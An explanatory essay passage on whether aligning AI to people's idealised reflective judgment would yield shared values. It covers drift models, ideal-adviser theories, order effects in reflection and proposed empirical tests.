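Forethought argues that agreement today is weak evidence that people would agree after long reflection, because they have done so little reflecting. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres, but far apart after 100 miles.

In a simple model of reflection, two people's values tend to drift further apart over time unless something pulls both people toward a common point. If each step of reflection moves each person one unit in a random, unrelated direction, they will typically be about 14 units apart after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. If each step also closes 1% of each person's distance from a common point, they end up about 10 units apart and stay at roughly that distance, however long they continue.

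An objective moral truth might lead different people to the same values. But Forethought expects that most people would find such a truth strange, so they might learn it and ignore it. For example, someone may suspect that after countless years of thought she could no longer justify spending money on her partner's birthday present instead of on a stranger, but she will probably buy the present anyway.

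If there is no objective moral truth, shared human nature would have to lead people to the same values, and Forethought thinks it is too weak to do so. People would have to agree on what well-being is, which experiences are best, and how to trade one good against another. Health seems like a shared value now because it helps with nearly any goal. Once everyone is healthy, a person who values pleasure and one who values satisfied preferences may want very different lives.

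If two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 such questions, and the questions are independent, they have about a 12% chance of agreeing on all 20. How much the remaining disagreements matter depends on whether value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks.

Forethought is more hopeful about bargaining. For example, one group could build its ideal society in the Milky Way and leave other galaxies to a group with different values. But bargaining requires several parties with something to trade, and if the AI obeys only Ana, no one else has anything to offer her.

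### Ideal advisers

In 1952, long before anyone proposed aligning an AI to idealised judgment, Roderick Firth analysed moral claims in terms of how an ideal observer would react, meaning someone impartial who knows all the relevant facts. Anyone who fits this description counts as an ideal observer, so the theory gives everyone the same answer only if all such observers would agree.

In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what she would want herself to want if she understood her situation fully and vividly and made no errors in reasoning. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88, comparing such theories with CEV, explain why this ideal self has to advise the real one. If Ana wants to see a film, she should look up when it starts, but an Ana who knew everything would already know the time and have no wish to look it up. Railton's theory doesn't require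 Ana's ideal self to agree with anyone else's.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that Ana may not have a single adviser, since her fully informed self at 30 might disagree with her fully informed self at 60. The adviser also needs to compare lives. Sobel thought that some lives can only be judged by living them, and that living one can bias a person's judgment of the next. The adviser would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that remembering a life is enough like living it, and worried that the process might drive the adviser mad. She might also find ordinary life so limited by comparison that she would think the real Ana better off dead.

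Connie Rosati added two objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarised in a review. First, the adviser needs empathy to understand how Ana's patients feel, but if the real Ana lacks empathy, she may not care what the adviser recommends. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order a dessert because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it. Second, Rosati doubted that one mind could fully appreciate both a life of close attention to others and a life of deliberate insensitivity, since each requires a different kind of person.

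Norlin thought Rosati had shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He suggested that Rosati might accept a weaker theory, in which the adviser knows only what Ana is capable of knowing. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replied that a person's ideals are among her motives. If Ana lacks empathy but wishes she had more, she already has a reason to listen to an adviser who has it.

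Muehlhauser and crazy88 consider replacing the single adviser with a parliament. An AI would simulate versions of Ana that started from different times and developed in different ways, and these versions would vote and trade with one another. Each version lives only one life, so none needs amnesia. Muehlhauser and crazy88 think this avoids all of Sobel's objections except the last. But each member would still have to judge lives she hasn't lived, and if most possible lives drove Ana mad, most members chosen at random would be mad.

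### Two Anas and two books

In an essay on the limits of idealised values, Carlsmith notes that the order of someone's experiences could change which values she ends up with, even if she eventually has all the same experiences.

Imagine two simulated Anas who know the same facts about the ward. On a scale of values, 1 means that only the total health of all patients matters, and 9 means that the hospital must never abandon people who depend on it. Both Anas start at 5. One book argues for 1 and another for 9. An Ana who reads a book moves halfway towards its position if that position is within 4 points of her own. Otherwise, she stays where she is.

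| | Reads the book on total health first | Reads the book on dependence first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 |
| After one book | 3 | 7 |
| After both books | 3 | 7 |
| After rereading both ten times | about 1 | about 9 |

One version of Ana closes the ward and the other keeps it open. More time to reflect doubles their disagreement, because each is persuaded only by the book she already partly believes.

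If each Ana waited until she had read both books and then gave them equal weight, she would finish at 5 in either order. Evidence about facts can work like this, since a careful reasoner who sees the same ambulance records reaches the same estimate whatever order they come in. It isn't clear that people read arguments about what matters this way, or that they should.

The builders could let Ana choose the method, but she may be undecided or choose badly. Letting the idealised Ana choose is circular, because each Ana in the example could approve of the order that produced her. Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty by imagining a novel that contains no factual errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Someone has to decide whether an altruist's idealised self reads the novel, and the altruist might see it as brainwashing before reading it and as a revelation afterwards.

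Counting the votes of 100 copies of Ana also leaves the decision to the builders, because they can close or save the ward by choosing which book 51 of the copies read first.

Carlsmith still thinks reflection can be useful. Versions of a person that disagree about the best future may all reject a life spent eating bricks, so reflection might rule out the worst plans without identifying the best one. Christiano, in a comment on the essay, agreed that idealised judgment works better as a guide than as a definition of what is good. He suggested improving a person's situation in small steps, each supporting the next. This would help with urgent problems such as violent conflict, but it may not prevent people's values from diverging, since both Anas could have approved every step they took.

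### What the evidence shows

Surveys offer some support for convergence. Forethought cites the World Values Survey, which links industrialisation to a shift from traditional to secular values, and from concern with survival to self-expression. But this shift may be a one-off event that could have gone differently, or a result of economic conditions that advanced AI will end. Pressure to conform can also produce apparent agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

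Professional philosophers have spent more time than most people thinking about ethics, and they haven't converged. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, roughly a third favoured each of three approaches, which focus on consequences, duties or character. They agreed more about the familiar trolley case, in which 63% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and 13% would not. This fits Alexander's view that moral theories agree in familiar cases but diverge in unfamiliar ones. However, a career in philosophy is very short compared with the period of reflection these schemes involve.

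The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman showed people moral dilemmas in different orders. The order changed professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, and affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a later experiment, encouraging people to reflect didn't remove such effects. These tests were brief, so we can't tell from them whether the effects would fade after a week or grow, as they do for the two Anas.

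Group discussion can bring people's views closer together. In a 2019 experiment called America in One Room, about 500 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing policy proposals with balanced briefing material. Republicans and Democrats moved towards each other on many of the most divisive proposals. However, they were citizens of one country discussing current policies, and some of the movement probably came from learning facts.

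There is also little sign that wealth alone leads people to act on shared altruistic values. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their $16 trillion in wealth would earn at a 5% annual return.

### What would count as a test

Forethought expects that advanced AI will eventually let each person run billions of simulated reflections, with different starting points and methods. Researchers could then test whether different people reach the same values before giving anyone's conclusions authority. They might take 100 people, including some with views that most of us find repellent, and run each person's reflection 100 times, changing the books, companions and starting mood each time. Comparing the results would show how much the conclusions depend on the person and how much on the process.

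| Copies of the same person | Different people | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| End close together | End close together | The choice of person matters little |
| End close together | End far apart | The choice of person decides the outcome |
| End far apart | End about equally far apart | The details of the process matter more than the choice of person |

The questions would have to include extreme cases, such as whether to replace humanity with happier beings, because we would learn almost nothing from agreement about theft. To test Herd's prediction, the researchers would also have to write down beforehand what counts as libertarian utilitarianism, including how much a ruler may keep for himself.

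Today's twins couldn't provide this test. They share a language model, so 100 of them might agree only because of that model's opinions. Even if the twins used a mix of models, researchers would need to check the early stages against real people.

Researchers could start with a small study that needs no simulation. Volunteers could spend a year reading the same arguments in randomly assigned orders and give their answers privately, so that nobody gains by conforming. The researchers would measure how far apart the answers were each month, and again a year after the reading ended. Even if the gaps shrank, they might widen again when the volunteers reached questions the reading hadn't covered. If the order still made a large difference after two years, anyone who proposed to rely on Ana's reflection would have to explain what more time would change.
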